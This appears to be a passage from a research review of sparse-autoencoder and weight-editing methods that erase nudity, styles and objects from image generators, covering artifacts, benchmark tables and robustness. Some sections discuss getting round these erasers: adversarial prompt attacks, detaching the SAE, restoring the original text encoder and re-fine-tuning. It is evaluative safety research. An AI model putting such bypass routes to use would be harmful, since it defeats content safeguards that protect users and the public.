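Replacement depends on detecting the object, and SAeUron's features don't detect some objects well enough. The artifact rate for birds falls from 98.0% to 3.9%, but for dogs it only falls from 56.9% to 52.9%, or from 29 to 27 of the 51 images. For humans it stays at 31.4%. In their analysis of SAEmnesia, Cassano and colleagues attribute such differences to how well the SAE detects each object, not to the objects themselves. That fits the results for humans, whom SAeUron also fails to remove by suppression.

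For nudity, replacement is a mixed success. The table gives NudeNet detections on the I2P prompts, where unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 743.

| SAE | Suppression | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 18 | 21 |
| SAEmnesia, one feature | 47 | 27 |
| SAEmnesia, two features | 9 | 7 |

The difference of three detections for SAeUron hardly matters. Its mix changes a little, with more bellies and female breasts and fewer armpits.

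When SAEmnesia suppresses nudity, Qwen2-VL finds artifacts in 98% of the resulting images, and replacement lowers this to 39.7%. NudeNet can't detect a body in a badly damaged image, so some of SAEmnesia's success on this test probably comes from ruining the pictures. The usual quality checks miss this because they use everyday captions, which rarely activate the nudity features. Many I2P prompts don't mention nudity at all, so some users would get a ruined picture for a request that looked harmless. An image service might accept the damage if it affected only requests for pornography.

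### Whether a missing error term causes the damage

The comparison between the two edits may be flawed because they seem to handle the SAE's reconstruction error differently. Cywiński and Deja add the error back after they edit the features. Eval-Learn, the separate reimplementation of SAeUron, also applies a "residual correction" after reconstruction. Cassano and colleagues write suppression as a full reconstruction, with no error added back, and the edit rule given in *SAEmnesia* has no error term either.

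This may be only a simplification in the write-up, since the Turin group say they ran SAeUron's public code. If they did drop the reconstruction error, every picture would lose detail, even those without the target concept. Replacement would then look better partly because it doesn't pass anything through the decoder.

Consistent with this suspicion, the classifier recognises the style in 74.14% of SAeUron's pictures in these tests, compared with 95.58% in the published version. *SAEmnesia* lists the same suppression factors for SAeUron as Cywiński and Deja do, so those don't explain the gap. But SAeUron's January preprint scored a similarly low 76.78%, so an early version of the code could explain the gap just as well.

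But a missing error term can't explain the abnormal lengths. The error is part of the original vector, so leaving it out usually shortens the vector, by about 10% if 18.1% of the variance is missing, as with SAeUron's object SAE. Cassano and colleagues measured lengths up to ten times normal, which only the multiplier can produce. It is still unclear how many of the artifacts come from suppression and how many from reconstruction. Running the model with the SAE attached and no feature changed would separate the two. The 2% baseline can't, because it comes from the model without an SAE.

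### Why suppression needs such large multipliers

Cassano and colleagues conclude that a sparse feature is not inherently suitable as a control, even when it represents a single concept. Their padding experiments suggest a narrower explanation for some of the problems. Suppression acts only where a feature is active, so it should be compared with replacement without padding, which changes roughly the same positions. The figures are UA in percent.

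| SAE | Suppression | Replacement, no padding | Replacement, padding of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.16 | 49.12 | 85.37 |
| SAEmnesia | 94.65 | 77.84 | 91.37 |
| Guided SAE | 78.14 | 93.33 | 94.02 |

Replacing only the positions that SAeUron's features mark removes the object in about half of the pictures. The features evidently cover only parts of it, such as a dog's ears, and the model can draw a recognisable dog from the rest. Suppression at the same positions removes it in 87%, presumably because the large multiplier produces a very large negative activation that spreads through the later layers and affects the unmarked parts as well. If so, the multiplier compensates for an incomplete mask, but the same spread also damages the background and causes the artifacts.

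The guided SAE hardly needs padding, which suggests its feature covers nearly the whole object. Increasing the padding to 2 raises SAeUron's removal to 88.82%, but it lowers the share of other objects kept to 85.16% for SAEmnesia and 84.61% for the guided SAE.

If strong multipliers cause the damage, smaller ones might avoid it. SAEParate, which isn't among the four SAEs in the study, removes about 95% of objects with much smaller multipliers than SAeUron's. Measuring SAEParate's artifact rate would be a good test of whether suppression has to damage images.

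Styles would be another test, because SAeUron can remove them with only a gentle edit. Cassano and colleagues measure artifacts only for objects and nudity, and their own method would be hard to use on a style because a style usually covers the whole picture and leaves no clean position to copy from. A close-up of a face poses a similar problem.

It is also unclear whether replacement works because the copied activations are normal. When the group filled the mask with Gaussian noise instead of copied vectors, SAEmnesia's mean score was 89.86%, compared with 90.95% for copying, so removal and retention hardly depend on where the new vectors come from. The claim about normal activations concerns artifacts, however, so the artifact rate with noise would be more informative than these scores.

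### Detecting and steering in language models

Language model researchers had already found that steering with SAE features works poorly. In 2024, Farrell, Lau and Conmy needed negative scaling to remove biology knowledge, and they found side effects at least as large as those of an existing unlearning method. *Can Sparse Autoencoders Be Used to Decompose and Interpret Steering Vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) examines vectors that researchers add to a language model's activations to change its behaviour. These vectors fall outside the distribution that SAEs are trained on, and they often point against a feature direction, which an SAE can't represent because its activations can't be negative. Using a negative multiplier in an image generator also creates a component that points against a feature direction.

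*AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, is the broadest comparison. It tests methods for steering a language model towards a concept and for detecting the concept in its activations. The main result is that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders, with plain prompting the best method for steering.

The language results are less favourable to SAEs than those of Cassano and colleagues, because SAEs lost on detection too. One of the best detectors in AxBench was a difference in means, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. Computing it requires two sets of labelled examples but no dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data whose true features they knew, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features.

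A low recovery rate may not matter for erasing dogs, as long as one of the recovered features is active on dogs. Evidence from image generators shows that useful detectors exist, since patch replacement could not have removed 94% of objects with masks in the wrong place. But replacement needs only a map of where the object is, so the detector may not have to be an SAE. A difference in means could supply the map, and so could the denoiser's own cross-attention, which already links each position to the words of the prompt and needs no extra training. Cassano and colleagues compare SAEs with one another, so their results don't show whether any SAE finds objects better than these simpler alternatives.

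## August to October 2026: newer SAE erasers and the weight-editing methods they compete with

Two methods from late 2026 use an SAE only while fine-tuning the denoiser, so the finished model has no add-on that a user could detach. *PEAK*, from August, pushes the concept's features towards zero. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026), from October, trains one block to imitate an SAE edit. SharedSAE, which Lei and Yao released the same month, still edits activations during generation but needs only one dictionary for four blocks and all denoising steps. All three remove nudity very well. The papers rarely test SAE methods alongside the latest erasers that don't use an SAE, so how the two kinds compare is much less clear.

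### Training the features towards zero

*PEAK* places its SAEs in Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the two blocks that SAeUron uses, up.1.1 and up.1.2. Each SAE has an unusually small dictionary, with 1,280 features for vectors of 1,280 numbers. SAeUron's dictionaries are 16 times as large, so each *PEAK* feature probably has to cover more.

To find the features for nudity, the group had GPT-5.5 write 100 pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whether they mention it. Each feature gets a score on both halves of the pairs:

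$$S_f = (\text{average activation over all steps}) \times (\text{share of steps at which } f \text{ is among the most active})$$

For example, a feature that averages 0.4 and is among the most active at 90% of the steps scores 0.36, while one that averages 1.2 but is among the most active at only 10% of the steps scores 0.12. PEAK keeps a feature if its score is above a chosen percentile on the nude prompts but not on the others.

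In the group's tests of this rule, each version selected seven features. Selecting them by the full score left 6 NudeNet detections on I2P, compared with 8 using activation alone and 9 using frequency alone. Seven random features left 619, more than the unmodified model's 582. Finding relevant features clearly matters much more than which of the three scores is used to find them.

For fine-tuning, the frozen original model runs one to eight denoising steps on a prompt that names the concept. The original and a trainable copy then both process the half-finished grid, and the SAE encodes what each of them computes at the chosen block. With $z_f$ for the copy's activations, $z_f^0$ for the original's and $F$ for the selected features, the loss is

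$$L = \underset{f \in F}{\mathrm{mean}}\; z_f^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\underset{f \notin F}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\big(z_f - z_f^0\big)^2$$

The first term removes the concept, and the second keeps every other feature unchanged. Training takes 100 steps, changes only the cross-attention weights and uses $\lambda = 0.02$. At $\lambda = 0$, detections fall to zero, but the CLIPScore on everyday captions drops from 26.63 to 16.64, which means the images match their captions much less closely.

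The loss covers only what the SAE encodes, so it neither protects nor cleans up the part of the activations that the SAE can't reconstruct. It also stops at the chosen block, so the cross-attention layers after that block get no training signal and should keep their original weights.

In PEAK's tests, erasure is "precise" if everyday captions and unrelated concepts still give the right pictures, and "persistent" if the concept stays erased under adversarial prompts. PEAK does well on both. The group didn't test whether a user could fine-tune the concept back in, which is an obvious thing to try once the weights are public.

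The table shows nudity detections on I2P, with CLIPScore and FID on 1,000 everyday captions. STEREO and ReCARE are recent fine-tuned erasers.

| Method | Detections | CLIPScore | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unmodified | 582 | 26.63 | – |
| PEAK | 6 | 26.46 | 41.59 |
| STEREO | 6 | 25.16 | 54.24 |
| ReCARE | 7 | 25.53 | 50.56 |
| TraSCE | 15 | 25.05 | 69.53 |
| AdvUnlearn | 21 | 23.96 | 49.11 |
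| RECE | 54 | 26.14 | 42.19 |
| ESD | 70 | 25.64 | 47.46 |
| UCE | 138 | 26.32 | 46.21 |

PEAK removes no more nudity than STEREO, but it does less harm to ordinary pictures. RECE is nearly as gentle and leaves nine times as many detections. (The SAE's training data included what the group call a separate split of I2P. They also describe the test set as 4,703 prompts, which is all of I2P, so the two may overlap.)

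PEAK's lead over UCE is smaller on other concepts. After an edit to remove Snoopy, a CLIP classifier recognises him in 0.00% of PEAK's pictures and 0.38% of UCE's, and recognises other characters in 94.84% of PEAK's and 95.13% of UCE's. After an edit to remove Van Gogh's style, the style remains in about 14% of pictures with either method, but PEAK keeps 81.58% of other styles and UCE keeps 73.25%.

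PEAK also removed Mario almost completely, although no prompt in the SAE's training data mentioned him. This is better than the roughly 50% to 75% that earlier SAE erasers reached on unfamiliar styles, but the result covers only one, very recognisable character.

In a smaller experiment, PEAK set six nudity features to zero during generation. Detections of armpits, bellies and breasts fell from 530 to 7, compared with 1 for the fine-tuned model. Most of the removal therefore comes from choosing the right features, and the main benefit of fine-tuning is that users can't switch the removal off. The result contrasts with SAeUron, which removed almost nothing when it set features for cats, dogs and towers to zero. The smaller dictionary may explain the difference, or nudity may be easier to ablate than animals and towers.

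Zeroing the three breast features also reduced the number of armpits from 115 to 38 and bellies from 132 to 52, so the group's description of these features as controlling separate body parts is only partly true.

Much of PEAK argues against SAE erasers, but its tables include none. The tables also omit SPEED, a weight-editing eraser that shares three authors with PEAK.

### Training one block to imitate an SAE edit

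For their main experiments, Xiahou and colleagues reuse the four SAEs that Surkov and colleagues published for SDXL Turbo. Using 50 prompts per concept, they score every feature much as Cywiński and Deja do. They pick the block with the highest-scoring feature and keep every feature in that block that scores at least a fifth as high. This gives two features for nudity, two for Van Gogh, eight for churches and nine for parachutes. The Van Gogh features are in up.0.1, the style block, and the rest are in down.2.1.

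The fine-tuning then works as follows:

1. The model runs once on prompts with the concept and prompts without it, while the researchers store the chosen block's inputs and outputs.
2. For prompts with the concept, they multiply the top feature by a negative factor $a$ and the other selected features by a smaller share of $a$, in proportion to their scores.
3. They decode the changed features and add the result to the block's input, which gives the output they want the block to produce.
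4. They train the block to produce this new output for concept prompts and its old output for all other prompts.

For nudity, $a = -8$. If the top feature has an activation of 2.0, its target is −16. A second feature with half the score and an activation of 1.0 gets a target of −4.

Because the inputs are stored, training doesn't have to run the rest of the denoiser. This cuts the time for 100 passes through the data from 1,250 to 670 seconds on an NVIDIA A800, and with lower numerical precision, training for one concept takes less than three minutes. The method edits only one block of SDXL Turbo, but that block is large, so the edit changes 13.64% of the U-Net's parameters, slightly more than UCE's 13.27%.

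The table gives averages over the four concepts. The first figure is the percentage of images in which a classifier no longer detects the concept. The second is the FID between the edited and original models' images on prompts without the concept, where lower is better. ConceptPrune zeroes the weights of neurons that respond to the concept.

| Method | SDXL Turbo, 4 steps | SDXL, 30 steps | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 50 steps |
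|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Acupuncturist | 69.1 / 30.5 | 89.2 / 43.4 | 95.4 / 82.3 |
| SAeUron | 22.9 / 27.8 | 42.1 / 47.4 | 97.4 / 266.8 |
| ConceptPrune | 45.0 / 37.4 | 77.9 / 197.3 | 51.3 / 81.1 |
| UCE | 31.7 / 25.0 | 45.0 / 96.7 | 66.2 / 65.1 |
| ESD | 28.2 / 37.5 | 41.6 / 81.0 | 73.3 / 87.0 |

Concept Acupuncturist has a large lead on both SDXL models. On SDXL Turbo, it removes 97.6% of nudity but only 46.0% of parachutes, and it often leaves scraps of parachute fabric behind.

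The SAeUron results need some caution. An FID of 266.8 means that SAeUron badly damaged images unrelated to the concept. Cywiński and Deja found only slight damage to everyday images from the same model, so the settings here were probably poor. They also never tuned SAeUron for SDXL.

The large gap on Turbo is also odd because Concept Acupuncturist trains a block to copy the output of an SAE edit, and a copy shouldn't normally remove much more than the edit itself. The gain over SAeUron therefore probably comes from the choice of blocks, features and factors rather than from writing the edit into the weights. Running the same edit during generation would settle this, but Xiahou and colleagues don't report that test.

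They also criticise SAeUron for causing artifacts, citing the study that proposed patch replacement, but their own training targets come from the same kind of negative multiplier. The formula for these targets also leaves out the SAE's reconstruction error, so the block learns to drop some detail whenever the concept appears. They measure FID only on unrelated prompts, so it would not detect either problem. They do report that multipliers near −10 make pictures visibly worse, and that removing nudity sometimes removes the whole person.

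"Precise" has a special meaning in this paper. Xiahou and colleagues measure it inside the model, by comparing the 20 most active SAE features before and after the edit:

$$\mathrm{FO} = \frac{(1 - r_c) + r_{\neg c}}{2}$$

Here $r_c$ is the share of those features that stay the same on prompts with the concept, and $r_{\neg c}$ is the share that stay the same on other prompts. An unedited model scores 0.5. If 2 of the 20 features stay the same on prompts with nudity and all 20 do on other prompts, the score is 0.95. Concept Acupuncturist averages 0.90, ESD 0.76, ConceptPrune 0.58 and UCE 0.57.

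Xiahou and colleagues concede that this favours methods based on SAEs, and theirs is trained to change exactly these features. A high score also doesn't guarantee good pictures. ESD gets 0.93 for parachutes, the highest in the test, but Xiahou and colleagues describe its parachute pictures as abstract and distorted.

Persistence here mainly means that the edit is part of the weights. The edits can also be combined. Nudity and Van Gogh are in different blocks, so one model can include both edited blocks, and removal of each concept changed by at most half a point. Churches and parachutes share a block, so they need two fine-tuning runs, one after the other, and removal of churches then fell from 80% to 64%. In both cases, FID rose by between 9 and 20 points.

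### One dictionary for four blocks and 50 steps

Lei and Yao tracked concepts through 50 steps of SDXL generation and found that activity in the down.2.1 block fades over time, while mid.0 and up.0.1 account for a growing share. An eraser with separate SAEs for these three blocks and up.0.0 has to search four unrelated dictionaries for the same concept. SharedSAE instead uses a single dictionary of 10,240 features for all four blocks.

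The difficulty is that activations look different in each block and at each step. To compensate, Lei and Yao change what goes into the encoder. If $x$ is the update from block $b$ at step $t$, the features are

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}\,(A_b(x/\sigma_b) - b_{pre}) + b_z + \phi(t) + \phi_b(t)\big)\Big)$$

Dividing by $\sigma_b$ gives the blocks a similar scale. $A_b$ is a small learned correction for each block, which multiplies the vector by a rank-16 matrix and adds the result to the original vector. The term $\phi(t)$ raises or lowers each feature according to the step, and $\phi_b(t)$ adds a small adjustment for the block. TopK keeps 20 features. An extra loss pulls each block's average feature activations towards those of mid.0, so that the blocks use the dictionary in a similar way.

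Sharing reduces the number of SAE parameters from 104.9 million to 28.1 million, but its effect on reconstruction is uncertain. SharedSAE leaves 40.0% of the variance unexplained, compared with the 49.2% that Lei and Yao measured for separate one-step SAEs. These figures aren't directly comparable because the separate SAEs ran on SDXL Turbo, while SharedSAE ran on 50-step SDXL. A fair comparison needs four separate SAEs trained on the same SDXL activations as SharedSAE.

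The features selected from this dictionary also depend more on the random seed. When Lei and Yao searched for a concept's top ten features using different seeds, the overlap between the two lists was 0.525, or roughly seven shared features, compared with 0.737 for the Turbo SAEs. They attribute the lower overlap to randomness building up over 50 steps, and they average over several seeds.

SharedSAE chooses features separately for each block, using matched prompts and SAeUron's importance score. It discards features that are active more than 90% of the time and keeps the top ten. During generation, the eraser subtracts these features, giving lower-ranked ones less weight. At the strength used for nudity and the average timing weight, this multiplies the top feature by −4 and the tenth by 0.5. Lei and Yao also cap the average relative change at 0.2 per step, which may prevent some of the extreme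 activations that SAeUron causes, though they don't measure artifacts.

NudeNet detected exposed body parts in 139 of the unmodified model's I2P images. With SharedSAE, it detected them in only one of these cases, where a foot was visible. This is remarkable for a dictionary trained on 10,000 everyday captions. But a model that produced only blank images would have had no detections at all, and Lei and Yao report neither image quality nor retention of other concepts, so we can't tell how selective the erasure is.

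The evidence for erasing objects is a set of example images covering 16 concepts. Erasing a horse can replace it with a person of similar outline, and erasing a green truck can leave the green behind. Feature 6223 is active on cats, dogs and horses, so the feature sharing that caused problems for SAeUron also occurs here.

Styles are harder to remove. Raising the number of features per block from 10 to 50 weakened cyberpunk, Monet, ukiyo-e, Van Gogh and watercolour, but did not fully remove any of them. SAeUron needed only one feature per style, but its styles were the artificial ones from UnlearnCanvas, which the SAE had seen in training. Lei and Yao's filter may contribute to the incomplete removal, because a style affects most of the picture and its features can easily exceed the 90% limit. In their cyberpunk example, the filter discards many of the most active features.

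### Beyond Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5

Researchers have now measured how well SAE erasure works on SDXL and SDXL Turbo. Both models still have U-Nets, and the features that Surkov and colleagues found in Turbo can be used in both. Xiahou and colleagues select the same two nudity features in each model.

Most of the evidence on transformer denoisers is about finding features. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues built *TIDE*, presented at AAAI 2026, to interpret these models. According to Lei and Yao, TIDE scales and shifts the SAE's input by amounts that depend on the timestep, so that one dictionary can work for activations that change during generation.

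*PEAK* removes Flux's transformer blocks one at a time, finds that block 35 has a strong effect on objects, and trains its SAE there. It shows pictures in which the target has disappeared but, like the earlier Flux papers, gives no removal or retention scores.

Among these SAE erasers, only SAEParate has removal scores on a transformer, from a preliminary test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium Turbo. EraseSAE extends SAE-based erasure to video generators.

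### Current erasers that use no SAE

SPEED, presented at ICLR 2026, edits weights with a closed-form calculation, as UCE does. It restricts the change to the null space of the protected concepts. If $\Delta$ is the change to a weight matrix and $c_j$ is the text vector of a protected concept, then $\Delta c_j = 0$, so the layer's output for $c_j$ stays the same.

SPACE, from Novello and Tonello, adds a penalty to UCE's objective:

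$$\min_W\; L_{UCE}(W) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}|$$

With the penalty, the problem has no closed-form solution, so the method repeats an update up to 1,000 times. Each update takes a step that lowers $L_{UCE}$, then moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, setting weights closer to zero than that amount to exactly zero. With an amount of 0.1, a weight of 0.35 becomes 0.25 and a weight of −0.04 becomes 0. Afterwards, 80% to 90% of the edited cross-attention weights are zero.

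Novello and Tonello tested several erasers on SDXL. The table shows how often, in percent, CLIP still recognises each style after an edit to remove Van Gogh, and how much space the edited weights take up.

| Method | Van Gogh | Monet | Picasso | Warhol | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, unmodified | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | – |
| SPACE | 72 | 88 | 58 | 74 | 188 MB |
| CA | 76 | 88 | 82 | 92 | 630 MB |
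| UCE | 86 | 94 | 98 | 96 | 630 MB |
| SPEED | 92 | 94 | 100 | 96 | 402 MB |

Novello and Tonello say that SPACE has the best balance of removal and preservation, but their own figures don't support this for Van Gogh. SPACE removes slightly more of Van Gogh's style than CA does, but it damages Picasso's more than Van Gogh's. The penalty may be responsible, because it applies to the weights themselves rather than to how much they change, and so also deletes weights unrelated to the target. SPEED preserves the other styles but leaves Van Gogh's almost untouched.

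SPACE does better at removing nudity. On 142 I2P prompts, SDXL produced 61 pictures with exposed body parts. SPACE reduced this to 16, RECE to 23, UCE to 37 and SPEED to 51.

Lei and Yao list these results beside their own result for SharedSAE, which is 1 picture. They copied the competing figures from Novello and Tonello, and their own run of unmodified SDXL gave 59 pictures instead of 61. The gap between 1 and 16 is probably too large to come from differences in set-up. But it measures only removal, and SharedSAE has no retention score to compare with SPACE's.

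*TEA* (Farashah, Shi et al., 2026) fine-tunes only the text encoder, not the denoiser. It pairs each unwanted prompt with a harmless one, such as a topless woman in a garden and a woman in a summer dress in a garden. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the two prompts' vectors apart, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. Another loss keeps the harmless prompts' vectors near their original values.

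The reasoning is that a frozen generator can't draw a difference that its input doesn't contain. Let $R_c$ be the share of pictures that show the concept on unwanted prompts, and $R_a$ the share on harmless ones. Farashah and colleagues prove that

$$R_c \le R_a + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d$$

where $d$ is twice the largest difference that any classifier from a suitable family can find between the two groups of vectors. If 1% of the pictures from harmless prompts show nudity, and the best classifier flags the unwanted prompts' vectors only 4 percentage points more often than the harmless ones, then at most 5% of the pictures from unwanted prompts can show it. The bound covers prompts like those in the pairs. It promises nothing about prompts of a very different kind, and a discriminator that fails to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none.

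Farashah and colleagues report that TEA had the lowest attack success rate of the methods they compared on Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose denoiser is a transformer. But TEA is easier to undo than an edit to the denoiser. Many generators use standard public text encoders, so a user with the model files could put the original encoder back.

None of the three SAE papers includes SPEED, SPACE or TEA in its tests, so the two groups can't be reliably ranked on both removal and selectivity. The best direct evidence on current SAE methods is still the comparison with older weight-editing erasers, which PEAK and Concept Acupuncturist mostly outperform.

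Speeds are no easier to compare, because the groups use different hardware. SPACE takes under two minutes per edit on an RTX 5090, compared with 17 minutes for CA, and TEA trains in seconds. Concept Acupuncturist is about as fast as SPACE if someone has already published an SAE for the model. PEAK's fine-tuning is short, but its SAE must first train for 210,000 steps of 4,096 vectors each, or about 860 million vectors per block. With all of these methods, generation runs at or very near its original speed. SAeUron, by contrast, made each picture take 73.3% longer in Xiahou and colleagues' test on four-step SDXL Turbo, though Cywiński and Deja measured an increase of only 1.92% in their own set-up.

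## 2025 to November 2026: adversarial prompts and traces left after erasure

SAE erasers resist adversarial prompts well when the target is nudity or a style. For objects, the benchmark scores fall sharply under attack, but it is disputed whether the objects really come back. Erased concepts can also be recovered without changing the prompt. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to restore concepts that weight-editing erasers had suppressed.

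### Nudity and styles under attack

Cywiński and Deja used the 143 nudity prompts to test SAeUron against UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that fits its prompts to the target model. The table gives the percentage of prompts that produce nudity.

| Method | Before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 0.00 | 1.40 |
| EDiff | 0.00 | 2.11 |
| SHS | 0.00 | 7.04 |
| SalUn | 1.41 | 11.27 |
| AdvUnlearn | 7.75 | 21.13 |
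| MACE | 9.10 | 74.57 |
| RECE | 13.38 | 75.42 |
| ESD | 20.42 | 76.05 |
| UCE | 21.83 | 79.58 |

SAeUron has the lowest rate after the attack, but the difference between its 1.40% and EDiff's 2.11% is only one prompt (two versus three). EDiff and SHS, another fine-tuned eraser, damage a lot of other content on UnlearnCanvas. SalUn is a stronger alternative to SAeUron because it preserves other concepts well and still keeps the rate to 11.27%.

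Cywiński and Deja argue that erasers which fine-tune the model tend to mask a concept without removing it. Their results only partly fit this claim, because four of the methods that change weights stay below 22% after the attack, while the others exceed 74%. Changing the weights therefore doesn't by itself make an eraser fragile.

The attack also barely lowers SAeUron's unlearning accuracy (UA) for styles on UnlearnCanvas, while most competing methods lose a lot of accuracy. Cywiński and Deja credit this to filtering the denoiser's activations. The choice of block probably helps too, because information about style reaches the image almost entirely through the block that SAeUron edits, while information about objects can also reach it by other routes.

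### Do erased objects come back?

In an appendix, Cywiński and Deja report a large drop in UA for objects under attack. Cassano and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with SAeUron and SAEmnesia. They tried each method with its usual suppression and with patch replacement, which copies other parts of the picture over the object.

| Eraser | UA before attack | UA after attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
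| SAeUron, suppression | 83.7 | 34.2 | 49.5 |
| SAeUron, replacement | 84.6 | 28.3 | 56.3 |
| SAEmnesia, suppression | 97.6 | 57.5 | 40.1 |
| SAEmnesia, replacement | 91.1 | 56.2 | 34.9 |

Judged by the classifier, the attack makes SAeUron's erased objects recognisable in about two thirds of cases. Cywiński and Deja reply that most of these successes are false, because the classifier must name one of its 20 objects and a single lucky guess counts as a success. Their example images for buildings, flames, trees and statues show no sign of the target after an attack counted as successful.

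Both groups allow 40 attempts per prompt, so an attack can succeed by luck. If the classifier guessed at random, each attempt would have a 5% chance of getting the erased object's label, and 87% of attacks would succeed. The measured drop for SAeUron means that 59% of the attacks on hidden objects succeeded, and a 2.2% chance per attempt would be enough to produce that rate. For SAEmnesia, 1.3% would be enough. These calculations treat attempts as independent, but successive attempts produce similar pictures, so they show only that luck could explain the drop.

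Their other evidence is weaker. The average CLIPScore between the pictures and the object's name rises from 0.2329 before the attack to 0.2403 after a successful one. They give no score for pictures that do contain the object, so we can't judge the size of this rise. If such pictures averaged 0.28, for example, the object returning in about one picture in six could explain the rise, but so could a slight change in every picture.

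The reply also doesn't obviously explain why SAEmnesia does so much better than SAeUron, since both methods remove the object and leave the classifier to label an image without it. The classifier may label the two methods' images differently, or some of the objects SAeUron removed may really return.

Three checks would help to settle this:

- People, or a detector that can answer "none of these", could look at the pictures from successful attacks and judge whether the object is there.
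- Researchers could make 40 attempts with random additions to the prompt. Only successes beyond that rate would be due to the attack.
- They could count how often the classifier names some other absent object, such as a jellyfish, at least once in the same 40 attempts. If that happens as often as it names the target, the successes are probably luck.

The third check needs no new images if the researchers kept those from each attempt. Neither paper reports any of the three.

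Cassano and colleagues conclude that patch replacement improves results on adversarial attacks, but their table gives little support for this. They compare how much UA drops under attack. The drop is smaller for SAEmnesia with replacement because its UA before the attack is 6.5 points lower. After the attack, replacement has a slightly lower UA than suppression for SAEmnesia and a clearly lower one for SAeUron. Copying over a wider area around the object doesn't help either. UA after the attack is then 28.8% for SAeUron and 54.6% for SAEmnesia.

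This isn't surprising, because replacement and suppression use the same features to detect the object. Neither method would block a prompt that produces a dog without activating the chosen dog features.

### Erasers on the text side, and PEAK

Tian and colleagues expect erasers that edit the prompt's vectors to be harder to fool, even though the attacker controls the prompt. They cite earlier research in which erasing a concept from the text encoder gave the best robustness, and they report that Interpret-then-Deactivate also resists adversarial prompts. Concept Steerers did less well against Ring-A-Bell's attack prompts for violence, and a classifier still flagged over 40% of the resulting images.

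*PEAK* disagrees, arguing that text-side SAE methods only break the link between a word and its picture, so an adversarial prompt can recover the picture. But its tests include none of these methods. They do include AdvUnlearn, the eraser from the research that Tian and colleagues cite, and AdvUnlearn resists attacks about as well as PEAK does.

The table gives the percentage of nudity prompts that succeed on three benchmarks. Ring-A-Bell and MMA are black-box attacks, made without access to the erased model's weights, while UnlearnDiffAtk has full access to them.

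| Method | Ring-A-Bell | MMA | UnlearnDiffAtk, before | UnlearnDiffAtk, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unmodified | 94.74 | 96.50 | 88.14 | 98.31 |
| PEAK | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 16.10 |
| STEREO | 1.75 | 1.10 | 4.24 | 15.25 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.70 | 0.30 | 6.78 | 16.95 |
| ReCARE | 2.46 | 3.00 | 4.24 | 41.53 |
| RECE | 17.89 | 23.00 | 13.56 | 58.47 |
| MACE | 1.75 | 1.40 | 8.47 | 73.73 |
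| ESD | 40.70 | 6.70 | 16.95 | 83.05 |
| UCE | 16.14 | 24.20 | 25.42 | 86.44 |

(The paper prints 1.40 as STEREO's average on Ring-A-Bell, but its three scores average 1.75.)

PEAK's main result is a drop in the average attack success rate from 96.52% to 5.63%. Averaged the same way, the rate is 5.98% for AdvUnlearn and 6.03% for STEREO. The UnlearnDiffAtk percentages are consistent with a set of 118 prompts, of which 18 succeed against STEREO, 19 against PEAK and 20 against AdvUnlearn. The three methods are practically tied on robustness.

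MACE's measured robustness depends on the benchmark. Under 2% of the Ring-A-Bell and MMA prompts succeed against it, but 73.73% of prompts succeed after UnlearnDiffAtk fits them to the edited model. A good score on black-box tests like Ring-A-Bell and MMA is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

### Were the attacks aimed at the SAE?

PEAK's erasure is in the finished model's weights, so any attack that uses those weights also attacks the erasure. SAeUron's SAE is a separate part, so a researcher could fit the adversarial prompts to the denoiser alone and attach the SAE only for the final test. Cywiński and Deja don't state whether the SAE was attached while they fitted the prompts. Cassano and colleagues say that they follow the same set-up, but they don't specify this either.

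The meaning of the 1.40% figure for nudity depends heavily on whether the attack had access to the SAE. If it did not, the figure shows only that prompts fitted to one model fail on another, as they did with MACE.

Even with the SAE in place, UnlearnDiffAtk may have had little feedback to guide it. The attack improves its prompts gradually, so it needs to detect whether a small change has helped. SAeUron has two hard cut-offs, TopK and the activation threshold for each selected feature. Near a cut-off, small changes to the prompt can have no visible effect until one suddenly has a large effect. The attack's success rate can therefore be low because it lacked feedback.

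Comparing SAeUron with PEAK doesn't resolve this. After the attack, 1.40% of prompts succeed against SAeUron and 16.10% against PEAK, but these figures come from separate tests in two papers. Between the two tests, the success rates for AdvUnlearn, MACE, ESD and UCE differ by at most about 7 percentage points, while RECE's differ by 17. SAeUron may be more robust, or the attack on it may have been less well targeted.

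So the published rates for SAeUron are best treated as a lower bound on an attacker's success. A stricter evaluation would test prompts against the complete system and let the attacker know which features are suppressed.

An attacker who has the model files doesn't need adversarial prompts, because removing the SAE is quicker. The stricter test matters for a company that keeps its model on its own servers. The company can hide its SAE unless it uses a published one, such as Cywiński and Deja's, which anyone could study before sending prompts to the service.

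### Looking for erased concepts with SAE features

Shi and colleagues test what a weight edit leaves behind. They examine Stable Diffusion 1.4 after six erasers: UCE, MACE, SPEED, SDErasure and the two variants of ESD. The 13 targets are four everyday objects, four painters' styles, four copyrighted characters or logos, and nudity. The method, called SAE-Audit, works as follows:

1. The researchers write pairs of prompts that differ only in the target, such as the same scene with a cat and with a dog. They keep cases in which the original model draws the cat and the edited model doesn't.
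2. They pick the three blocks, out of 38 candidates, where the original model responds most clearly to the difference.
3. They train an SAE for each block on the original model's activations only, then use it to encode the activations of both models.
4. They select ten features per block that respond strongly to the cat in the original model and much less in the edited one.
5. While the edited model generates a picture, they add these features back at every position and every step, in the proportions measured in the original model. A detector then checks for a cat.

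The score for choosing features in step 4 is

$$V = A\,(1 - R)$$

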